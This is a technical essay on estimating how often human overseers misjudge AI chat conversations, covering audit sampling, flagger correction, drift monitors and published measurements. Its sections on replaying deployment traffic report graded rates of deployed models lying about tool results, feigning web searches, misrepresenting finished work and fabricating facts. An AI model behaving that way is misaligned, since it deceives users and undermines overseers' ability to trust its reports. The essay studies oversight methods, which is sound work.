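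The method becomes unstable where source cases are scarce. Suppose legal questions grow from 0.2% to 20% of traffic. A sample of 1,000 audited source cases contains about two legal ones, and each gets a weight of 100. If overseers misjudge 2% of the other cases, the estimate of α is 1.6% when they misjudge neither legal case, 11.6% when they misjudge one, and 21.6% when they misjudge both. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to 48. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) also describes most weights shrinking towards zero while a few become huge.

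Reducing the large weights makes the result steadier but biased. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes one way to do this, intended for training models, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the two legal cases get weights of 10 and together count as about 2% of traffic, although legal questions make up 20% of it.

If the source data contain no legal cases and developers rescale the weights to average one, as they often do, the estimate is the misjudged share of only the other 80% of traffic. The effective sample size is back at 1,000, so it doesn't reveal that the estimate leaves out a fifth of the traffic. *Mandoline* (2021) reports a related effect, in which having a few source cases inside the new region can distort the weights more than having none. A developer who knows the true ratios has a better check, which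 is the average weight before rescaling. Here that average is 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the share of traffic without source data.

### What the novel share implies about α

Reviewers can misjudge familiar cases. A company's reviewers could see code like that in the Python experiment's Conflicts task every day and keep approving its defect. New cases can also be easy to judge, like the language learners' conversations.

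Let a be the fraction of familiar traffic that is misjudged and b the fraction of new traffic. Then

α = (1 − s)a + sb.

Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy in the same way and describe the result as a ceiling on accuracy. But the equation alone limits nothing, because accuracy on the rare types could be high. For α, the developer knows only that b lies between 0 and 1, which gives

(1 − s)a ≤ α ≤ (1 − s)a + s.

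With a at 2%, the limits are:

| Novel share | Lowest possible α | Highest possible α |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 21.6% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95.1% |

For any known a, the range is as wide as the novel share. The new legal mistakes were 5% of traffic and all misjudged, so α was at the top of its range. In the language learners' case, it was at the bottom. Uncertainty about a widens the range. If a is estimated from 1,000 audited source cases, of which 20 were misjudged, then with a 5% novel share α could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 7.9%.

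These limits require knowing what share of traffic is novel, but mixture proportion estimation gives only a lower bound on that share unless irreducibility holds. A lower bound can't cap α, because if at least 20% of traffic is novel, all of it might be, and α could then have any value.

Counting deployment conversations by type gives a definite share of new traffic, but the difficulty is then in estimating *a*. With broad types such as "tax", almost nothing is new, but answers that apply a real rule to the wrong year belong to a familiar type, and *a* may have doubled without anyone knowing. With types narrow enough to isolate that mistake, most traffic may count as new, as in the last row of the table.

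For these limits, a type of case counts as familiar only if it has also been audited, because you can't tell from a thousand thumbs-up ratings on one kind of answer how often the ratings are wrong. Suppose a million rated conversations contain 5,000 types that occur once, while 1,000 audited conversations contain 40 such types. The unseen share is about 0.5% for the ratings and 4% for the audits, and the 4% figure is the relevant one for α.

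A developer can narrow the range by assuming that new cases aren't too different from familiar ones. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does this for a related problem, estimating the results of a decision rule that in some situations chooses actions nobody has tried there. It separates out the part of the estimate that the data don't cover, then bounds it by assuming, for example, that outcomes vary smoothly. If the misjudgement rate for new legal answers is within ten points of the 8% rate for tax answers, it is at most 18%. With a 5% novel share, α then lies between 1.9% and 2.8% instead of between 1.9% and 6.9%. Nearly all of that narrowing comes from the ten-point assumption, which the developer can test only by getting reference judgements on the new legal answers.

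## How many audited cases does a trustworthy estimate need?

A developer who gets reference judgements for a random sample of deployment conversations doesn't need to assume anything about how traffic has changed, because new topics, users and kinds of mistake appear in the sample about as often as they do in the traffic. However, this method requires thousands of audits a month when α is near 3%.

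### A random sample of this month's traffic

With n audited conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(α(1 − α)/n). For a share of 3% and a margin of half a percentage point,

n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005² ≈ 4,500.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many audits, or about 18,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% between two months, the developer needs about 3,800 audits in each month.

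Unlike the tests for changed traffic, this calculation doesn't require conversations to be independent, because the randomness comes from the developer's choice of which ones to audit. But every conversation must have had the same chance of selection. If reviewers can't open business customers' conversations, the estimate covers only the remaining conversations.

The label-shift route, which corrects the flagged fraction for the flagger's two error rates, needs more audits than this. To keep the error from the false-flag rate alone within half a point, the developer needs

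n₀ = 1.96² × 0.97² × 0.03 × 0.97 / (0.67² × 0.005²) ≈ 9,400

audited well-judged source cases, where 0.67 is the hit rate minus the false-flag rate. Allowing for uncertainty in the hit rate as well brings a random source sample to about 13,000.

The developer can reuse those 13,000 audits every month, so after three months it has done slightly fewer audits than the 13,500 that monthly samples of 4,500 would take. But any error in the reused audits affects every estimate. If they overestimate the false-flag rate by half a percentage point, every month's estimate will be about 0.7 points too low. The developer can also reuse them only while both of the flagger's rates stay the same, and checking that takes new audits.

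### Using the flagger to choose cases

A flagger can reduce the cost of a direct audit without any assumption about shift. The developer divides this month's traffic into flagged and unflagged piles, audits a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the piles:

estimate = 0.05 × (misjudged share of the flagged sample) + 0.95 × (misjudged share of the unflagged sample).

Neyman allocation, the best way to divide the audits, gives each pile a number of audits proportional to W × S. Here W is the pile's size and S = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of its verdicts, where p is the share of its cases that are misjudged.

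| | W | p | S | W × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.05 | 42% | 0.494 | 0.0247 |
| Not flagged | 0.95 | 0.95% | 0.097 | 0.0920 |

The number of audits needed is then

n = 1.96² × (0.0247 + 0.0920)² / 0.005² ≈ 2,100,

of which about 440 come from the flagged pile and 1,650 from the unflagged one. If an audit takes an expert twenty minutes (an invented figure), this reduces the work from 1,500 hours a month to 700.

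If the flagger gets worse, the estimate remains sound but becomes less precise, and its margin widens to reflect this. In the example of the new legal mistakes, α was 7% and the label-shift formula gave 2.5%. The same 2,100 audits would give 7% on average, with a margin of about 1.1 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. The 1,650 audits there will find only about 16 misjudged cases, each representing nearly 600 conversations. Flagged conversations contain far more mistakes, but using 95% of the audits on them would widen the margin to 1.8 points. Separating strong flags from weak ones reduces the total only slightly, to about 1,950 audits, because it leaves the unflagged group unchanged.

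Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on existing human judgements of model answers. They hid the judgements, revealed only those sampled under each design, and compared the resulting estimate with the full set. On preference data, sampling without the automatic scores gave 7% to 62% more squared error than dividing the answers into ten bins by score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size.

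Unequal sampling was riskier. For 19 systems that answer questions with citations, the researchers used the scores to predict which bins had the most varied human verdicts, then shifted labels to those bins. The squared error fell by 49.5% for one system and rose by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the top bin's scores were close to one, which implied that nearly all of its answers would pass, but people had accepted only 77% of them. Because of those scores, the rule cut the bin's labels from 25 to five. A developer who trusts the flagger too much could similarly label too few of the unflagged cases.

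The best split depends on the misjudged share in each pile, which the developer doesn't know in advance. A pilot audit can supply rough figures, but if its results decide where later audits go, pooling all the labels can make confidence intervals unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from one such procedure contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, which takes about 3,200 audits in the running example.

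More adaptive designs select individual cases. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a method that samples cases more often when a model is uncertain about them, but moves closer to uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their 19 systems, it beat uniform sampling for 18 of them but beat proportional sampling from score bins for only four.

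### When an audit finds nothing

If misjudged cases are very rare, an audit may not find any. The chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the share of cases that are misjudged. This chance falls to 5% when α is about 3/n, so an audit that finds none in 3,000 cases puts α below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

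A single misjudged case among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 audits with no misjudged cases. The rule also applies to each pile separately. If an audit of 1,650 unflagged conversations found none misjudged, up to 0.18% of the whole unflagged pile could still be misjudged, which is more than 1,700 conversations a month.

When a program can recognise failures, making them more common before sampling can help estimate their rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for faulty code, using executable tests to detect failures. One batch of 1,024 labelled outputs gave estimates that tracked direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. The method relies on generating new outputs at will,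 whereas α also depends on what users ask and how overseers respond.

### Correcting a cheap judge

Instead of using flags to choose cases, a developer can use them to adjust the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine cheap predictions for many cases with reference judgements for a few. Let f be 1 for a flagged case and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for a misjudged case and 0 otherwise. With N unaudited cases and n audited ones, the estimate is

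(average of f over the N unaudited cases) + (average of y − f over the n audited cases).

The first part is what the flagger reports, and the second corrects its average error. Suppose the flagger marks 5.0% of all traffic. In a random audit of 1,000 conversations, 54 are flagged and 33 are misjudged. The estimate is 5.0% + (33 − 54)/1,000, or 2.9%, compared with 3.3% from the audit alone. Its 95% margin is

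1.96 √(variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N).

For large samples, such intervals contain the true share at least 95% of the time, however bad the flagger is. The basic guarantee requires that the audited and unaudited cases come from the same distribution and that the flagger was built from other data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same cases to train a predictor and correct it makes the intervals too narrow.

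The first condition rules out combining last month's audits with this month's flags to reduce the number of new audits. On the source data, the flagged share exceeds α by 2.34 percentage points. When the language learners arrived, the flagger marked 5.74% of traffic. Subtracting the old 2.34 points would give an estimate of 3.4%, although the true share was still 2%.

A valid interval can still be wide. The hypothetical flagger is wrong on 3.8% of conversations, which is more than the share that are misjudged. Its flags therefore add more noise than they remove, and the basic method needs about 5,800 audits, compared with 4,500 without the flagger. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying f by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the variance. Here λ is about 0.41, the difference between the misjudgment rates of flagged and unflagged conversations. The estimate from the 1,000 audits becomes 3.3%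 + 0.41 × (5.0% − 5.4%), or 3.1%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this tuning reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between f and y. In the running example R² is 0.27, so the developer needs about 3,200 audits. Proportional sampling from the two piles requires the same number, because every case within a pile has the same flag. Once the sample has the right proportions, using the flag to correct the estimate doesn't help further. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same with finer scores. After they divided the answers into ten bins, the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only 1% to 5%.

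The following numbers of audits give a margin of half a point at α = 3%.

| Method | Audits | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift formula | 13,000 source cases | Once, while the flagger's rates hold |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 5,800 | Every month |
| Random audit | 4,500 | Every month |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 3,200 | Every month |
| Flagged and unflagged piles, proportional | 3,200 | Every month |
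| Flagged and unflagged piles, best split | 2,100 | Every month |

Chen and colleagues note that no asymptotically unbiased method can do better than the tuned version when the flag is yes or no. This limit applies when the audited cases are a random sample, so the best split of audits between flagged and unflagged conversations can beat it by sampling the flagged ones more heavily.

A better flagger would save more auditing, but perhaps not much more. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the reference labels needed by more than half. By similar arithmetic, a flagger whose errors are at least as common as misjudged cases can't reduce the size of a random audit by more than half. To do better when α is 3%, it must be right on over 97% of conversations.

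High agreement with the reference isn't enough either. A flagger that never marks anything agrees with the reference on 97% of conversations, slightly more than the hypothetical flagger, yet its estimate of α is zero. Dorner and colleagues note that, in general, a judge with 97% agreement can still produce an estimate that is off by three percentage points in either direction.

### Keeping the estimate current

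Monthly audits can miss a change for weeks. If the developer spreads the audits over the month, an anytime-valid test can check the results after each audit. Using the same kind of bets on audited verdicts as on flags, the test would need an average of at least about 1,350 audits to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, which would take just under three weeks at 70 audits a day.

Cheap judgements can make it a little faster to detect a harmful rise in average loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds the tuned correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for such a rise. At each step, the monitor receives a few audited cases and a larger number of unaudited ones. It uses only earlier data to set how much weight the cheap judge gets, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The limit on false alarms then holds for any kind of shift and any cheap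 judge.

In the paper's language-model experiment, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the false-alarm limit was 25%. A small model answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 it received harder ones that another model had failed. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 530. In an image experiment, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm in that experiment.

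Using the unlabelled cases therefore saved 30 of 530 labels in one experiment and 40 of 800 in the other. A stronger judge model saved more, with the alarm coming at about step 450 for GPT-4.1, compared with 509 for the weakest judge tested. Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment, including the early, easy questions.

The method in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) extracts more information from unlabelled cases by making stronger assumptions. At each step, it fits a predictor to a fresh batch of labelled cases and applies it to a batch of unlabelled ones. It does the same with 128 simulated batches in which nothing has changed. If the real batch has more predicted positives than the simulated ones typically do, the gambler's money grows.

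In simulations, the true share rose from 50% to 52%, and each step had 15 labelled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones. Adding the new test to existing ones helped most when the easily obtained feature's correlation with the truth was 0.3, and less when it was 0.7. The hypothetical flagger's correlation is 0.52. But these simulations had balanced classes, so they don't show how well the method would work for a share of 2% or 3%.

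When the test is about a share, its false-alarm limit holds only under label shift, so the start of the school term could cause a false alarm. Tenzer and colleagues also compared two language models on mathematics questions, using a third model's answers as the cheap judge. They state that this fits label shift only if the judge is equally accurate for both models. Fiedler found large differences in judge accuracy between two models' answers. The test also needs simulated batches from the unchanged distribution, and errors in that distribution can raise the false-alarm rate.

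### Regressions that an average hides

Looking at one type of traffic separately can reveal a change that is hard to detect in the overall share. Suppose coding makes up 5% of traffic and its misjudged share rises from 2% to 12%. The overall share rises by only half a percentage point, about the margin of error of a 4,500-case audit. But that audit would include about 225 coding conversations, and the number misjudged among them would rise from four or five to 27.

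Li found the same effect in *Who Drifted*, with a monitor in which a cheap language model scored every item and a stronger one rescored a sample. The simulated regression affected only the helpfulness of creative writing, and the cheap model couldn't detect it. A test that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the stronger model rescored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic and quality detected it at all three rescoring rates, including in 41 of 60 runs at 30%.

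Testing each topic separately requires a Bonferroni correction. With 20 topics, the gambler betting on each one has to reach 400 dollars instead of 20, which takes about twice as many audits of the affected topic. The developer also has to choose topics that isolate the regression. If the new mistakes occur in only a tenth of coding conversations, they may not show up in the coding average either.

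### Has the product changed, or the judge?

When the developer uses a language model to audit, an alarm may be due only to the provider updating that model. Li's anchor set can help distinguish such an update from a real change in the audited cases. It is a fixed set of answers with human labels that the auditing model regularly rescores.

The anchors are useful only with a test that limits false alarms. The repeated z-test raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams, and it raised the alarm too early in 16 of the 60 runs in which the judge did change. A classical detector with a properly calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 8%, but it detected the switch between Gemini versions only 8% of the time. The anytime-valid test nearly always detected that switch.

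Li's rule identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set waiting period after it, and otherwise identifies the product. The rule wrongly identifies the product when a change in the judge sets off the product alarm but the anchor alarm comes only after the waiting period has ended.

To test this, Li told the judge to be stricter and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 60 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 3 of 60 with 300 items. The number of anchors mattered more. After a larger simulated change, the rule never attributed the change to the product when there were 200 anchors and one was rescored for every five items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it did so in 48 of 60 runs.

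If both the judge and the product get worse, the rule is designed to attribute the decline to the judge, so the developer has to recheck the product once the judge is reliable again. The anchor test also pools all topics, which makes it less sensitive to a judge that has changed only on code. The human labels can also go out of date. After a change in tax law, a judge that applies the new law will disagree with the old labels and appear to have gotten worse.

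The same precaution makes sense for a human panel, whose members and habits also change, but it adds a lot of work. Li's better design rescored two anchors for every three live items the stronger judge examined. At that rate, a panel that audits 2,100 cases a month would also have to judge 1,400 anchors.

### What one audit has to establish

An audit that counts every disagreement between one overseer and the reference measures the overseer's overall error rate instead of α. With the earlier error rates of 60% inside the region and 5% outside it, the audit would give an estimate of 6.7% when α is 3%.

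Asking three overseers about each case, and counting it as misjudged when at least two are wrong, lowers the estimate to 2.6%. This is close to the truth partly by luck, because two kinds of error partly offset each other. If overseers err independently within each region, the rule catches only 65% of misjudged cases and wrongly counts 0.7% of the others. If α were 1%, the estimate would be 1.4%. Using more overseers per case would reduce both errors, and a developer who knows the two rates can correct for them. In either case, a random audit needs at least 13,500 overseer judgements in addition to its 4,500 reference judgements.

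Errors in the reference distort a direct audit just as a flagger's errors distort the flagged fraction. If the audit process recognises 90% of misjudged cases and wrongly counts 1% of well-judged ones, the estimate will average 3.7% when α is 3%. Auditing more cases would reduce the random error but not this bias.

Cases wrongly counted as misjudged cause most of the error in the estimate, and they are easier to find than the cases the first panel missed. In 4,500 audits, the first panel would report about 165 misjudged cases, 44 of them wrongly, and a second panel can re-examine all 165. Finding the missed cases is harder because there are only about 14 among the more than 4,300 that the first panel passed.

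### Panels, tests and outcomes

Expert panels can judge almost any kind of conversation, but their verdicts are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also says that adding newer models to the comparison becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A developer tracking α could therefore mistake a change of panel for a change in the traffic. Having both panels judge some of the same cases would show how their verdicts differ.

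Executable tests produce the same result every time and take few resources to run. They work for code and some mathematics, but only for the requirements someone has thought to test. In the Python experiment, using the visible checks as the reference would have meant counting every silent defect as correct code. The researchers could recognise the defects because they had planted them. A developer needs separate tests, written from the requirements and hidden from the model and the reviewer.

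Delayed outcomes can reveal mistakes that neither a panel nor a test would catch. A tax office may reject a deduction, or an engineer may trace a fault to a change that a reviewer approved. But these outcomes can take months to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Some mistakes also go unrecorded, such as a wrong tax answer that the user ignored or the tax office never checked. If only a third of misjudged cases ever lead to a recorded problem, a developer who treats the rest as well-judged will estimate α at 1% when it is 3%. Bad outcomes can also follow good advice, so someone still has to decide whether the answer was at fault.

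Established reference labels can contain many errors, especially for difficult cases, because choosing cases that models seem to get wrong also picks out mislabeled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images difficult for classifiers, and found that 32.4% of 5,464 labels in one half of it were wrong. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of apparent errors were on images whose labels were flagged as wrong.

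The flagged pile could have the same problem, because it contains the conversations that are hardest to judge. But it is only 5% of traffic, so the effect on α would be limited. If the panel wrongly counted 10% of the well-judged conversations there, the estimate would rise by 0.3 points. An error rate of only 1% in the unflagged pile would raise it by 0.9 points.

Automated reference labels still need checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared two model judges with a human annotator at finding wrong labels. In most of the other half of the benchmark, the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels the annotator found, and in one group of images they missed almost all. Corrected estimates for the whole benchmark ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which images were used to measure the judges' error rates. The estimate from the human labels was 36%.

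### Mistakes that auditors share with overseers

An audit misses any mistakes that its panel shares with the overseers. Suppose α is 3% and the panel makes the same mistake as the overseers on a third of misjudged cases. A 4,500-case audit will then give an estimate of about 2%, with a margin of 0.4 points, and nothing in the data will show that this is too low. Prediction-powered inference and both monitors would reproduce the error, because they all treat the panel's verdict as the truth.

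The trend can also mislead. If the developer uses the audits to improve the model and the overseers' guidelines, the mistakes that the panel recognises could fall from 2% of traffic to 0.5%, while those it shares with the overseers grow from 1% to 2.5%. The audit would show a three-quarters reduction, but α would still be 3%.

Shared mistakes are especially likely when models help produce the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluated judges of code quality on 54 items. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All of its agents and judges also came from one model family, so a weakness they share could be mistaken for accuracy.

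A developer can measure some of the mistakes that the panel shares with overseers by giving the panel cases whose answers are known independently, such as code with hidden tests or old tax questions that a court has settled. If the panel approves a third of the wrong answers that overseers approve, its audits miss about a third of such cases. Applying that figure to legal summaries or medical advice assumes that the panel is equally fallible there. Where no independent answer exists, the developer can't measure what the panel misses, and the audit gives only the share of cases on which overseers and experts disagree.

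## What have measurements on deployed chat models shown?

Companies have measured how often their deployed models misbehave, how users rate them and how well moderators apply a policy. Each measurement provides part of what a developer needs to estimate α, but none compares overseers' judgements with a reference on a representative sample of live conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

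OpenAI can forecast how often a model will misbehave by replaying conversations that users had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to the sampled message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The forecast is the share of replies it flags. After release, the same grader checks real traffic.

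The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, and a forecast that only reproduced those differences would also correlate well. Changes are harder to predict. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

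For disallowed content, the researchers compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Replaying conversations got 12 of 13 large changes right, and the existing test got seven. Three of the existing test's six misses were about extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Excluding those three changes, replaying conversations got nine of ten right and the existing test got seven.

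The assumption that rates would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. The forecast did well when rates changed a lot. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 replies per 100,000, and the forecast was 198. But fabricated facts rose only from 268 to 322, and the forecast was 127.

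The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, from differences between the old and new conversations. A change in conversations that multiplied α by 2.5 would raise it from, for example, 2% to 5%.

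Rates also varied while a single model was deployed. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than between models, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. A developer who audited one week before a release and one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 of these, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and counted instances of 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Of the resulting forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate.

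The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so this accuracy is enough to tell common problems from very rare ones. It would be of little use for tracking α, because with an estimate of 2%, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 22%.

Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little of the long, tool-based work in which such problems arise. An overseer could also easily miss these problems, so the public data are least reliable where misjudged cases are probably most common.

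### The grader and the thing it counts

In both studies, a GPT-5 grader produced the forecast and the production rate used to check it. If a model fabricates facts in 0.8% of replies and the grader catches 40% of these, the grader will report 0.32% in both the replay and production, and the forecast will look perfect. False flags could go unnoticed in the same way. The grader found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and a false-flag rate of one in 20,000 would produce all of them. OpenAI had validated the graders separately for its system cards, but the match between forecast and outcome is no further evidence that they are accurate.

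The rates give a rough idea of the scale of α, though even a perfect grader would measure misbehaviour rather than α itself. Four of the categories seem easy for users to miss: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims to have finished the work and false claims about tools. By the grader's count, these occurred in at most 1.0% of GPT-5.4's replies. If users missed all of them, they would account for about one percentage point of α, and less if users noticed some. Other mistakes could add much more. For example, the category for fabricated facts covers only statements that the model's reasoning had indicated were untrue, so it excludes a wrong tax answer based on a misreading of the rule.

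### How much do prompts change?

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* also uses WildChat, but to study changes in what people ask. It compares 192 pairs of samples of English prompts, drawn from different months, groups of users and places. Its main measure of similarity is MAUVE, which groups prompts by meaning and compares how common each group is in the two samples. A score near 1 means the samples are alike, and two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

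To find out whether the changes matter, the researchers fine-tuned 81 small models to imitate ChatGPT's original responses to prompts from one side of a pairing. They tested each model on prompts from the other side, against a model trained on prompts from that same side, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

| What differed | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
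| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The losses average 73%, which the paper's abstract presents as a large drop in performance. This figure is the share of comparisons lost and doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. For changes over time, the models lost only slightly more often than they won.

The size of a shift and the loss rate are fairly loosely related. As the time between training and testing grew, prompts became less similar and losses increased, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Prompts differed less between user groups than between months, yet the models lost twice as often across user groups. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, and the loss rate for that pair was 77%.

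The study's design may explain some of this. In the tests over time, the rival's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. The study also didn't report a loss rate for two models trained on random samples, which would show how one-sided the comparisons can be when nothing has shifted. The results are decent evidence that prompts change a lot, but a developer couldn't use a MAUVE score to predict how much worse a model will do. Predicting α would be harder still, since the study didn't measure whether people judged the answers correctly.

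### Users who approve of harmful conversations

The closest evidence about live users' judgement comes from ratings on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations in general.

This suggests that user approval is a poor guide in such conversations, but the result isn't an error rate. Nobody checked which user ratings were wrong, and a user may have liked something useful in an otherwise harmful exchange. The classifier's validation was also lenient. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that counts a "mild" rating as agreeing with a "moderate" one.

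In general traffic, the classifier found signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. If misjudgement varies as much by topic, an ordinary shift in what people ask about could change α considerably.

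### Evidence from moderation

Pinterest comes close to using the label-shift formula on live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. It samples popular and risky-looking items more heavily, has a language model label them, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone.

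People then check a random part of each day's sample to estimate the language model's hit rate and false-flag rate. Because the checked items are current, Pinterest doesn't have to assume that last year's rates still hold. It applies Rogan and Gladen's correction only when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share or when the model's disagreement with human labels is large enough to look like a real trend. Pinterest treats human labels as correct, so the result isn't an estimate of α.

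A related method uses labelled samples to calibrate a formula that converts model scores into violation rates, then applies that formula unchanged each day. In one experiment in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), direct labelling put the share of violating content at 3.83% without a product change and 3.67% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). The formula's daily estimates showed a significant reduction (p < 0.001). But if the product change altered the violation rate that corresponds to a given score, every day's estimate would be wrong in the same direction, and repeating the calculation wouldn't remove the error.

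Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, tested models and Pinterest's human reviewers on adult content that experts had labelled. They publish only differences from a single non-expert reviewer, but one model's miss rate was 22.6 percentage points lower than that reviewer's, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of violations.

A majority vote of three reviewers lowered the miss rate by only 4.0 points. If a single reviewer missed 25% of violations and the misses were independent, a majority of three would miss 16%, an improvement of nine points. The reviewers therefore probably missed many of the same items, which is the kind of error α is meant to capture. Independent misses could also explain the result, but only if a single reviewer missed about 42% of violations. Neither figure is a share of traffic, because about half of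 the test items were violations and the experts deliberately included difficult cases.

Careful reviewers missed problems in a smaller study too. In *Catching One in Five*, two people separately labelled 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The conversations were generated by a program and weighted towards difficult situations, so defects were probably more common than in real orders.

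### Evidence from medicine

In medical studies, the measured error rate can depend heavily on the review standard. *One note in three* (2026) examined three deployed products that write up notes of medical consultations. When only the review standard changed, the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97%. A developer who changed an expert panel's instructions between two audits could see a far larger change in α than any change in traffic would cause. The study doesn't measure how many of the errors doctors would catch.

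*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) comes closer to an audit of misjudged cases, though the overseer was an automated verifier. The verifier had accepted 14,274 claims about heart treatment, and experts checked 100 of them without seeing its reasoning or verdicts. They found five errors, including one claim that overstated the strength of a treatment recommendation. After weighting, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

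A second automated judge flagged the claims it disputed, and 27.3% of those were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. If those two groups cover all the accepted claims, the flagged ones were about 4% of the total and contained only about a third of the errors.

### A study that would measure α

None of these works estimates the misjudged share of live chat traffic or tests a label-shift estimate of it against a direct audit. An estimate may exist in a company's system card, a moderation transparency report or a medical journal. If not, a developer could produce one by auditing traffic to measure the flagger's error rates, then check the estimate with a second audit after traffic has changed.

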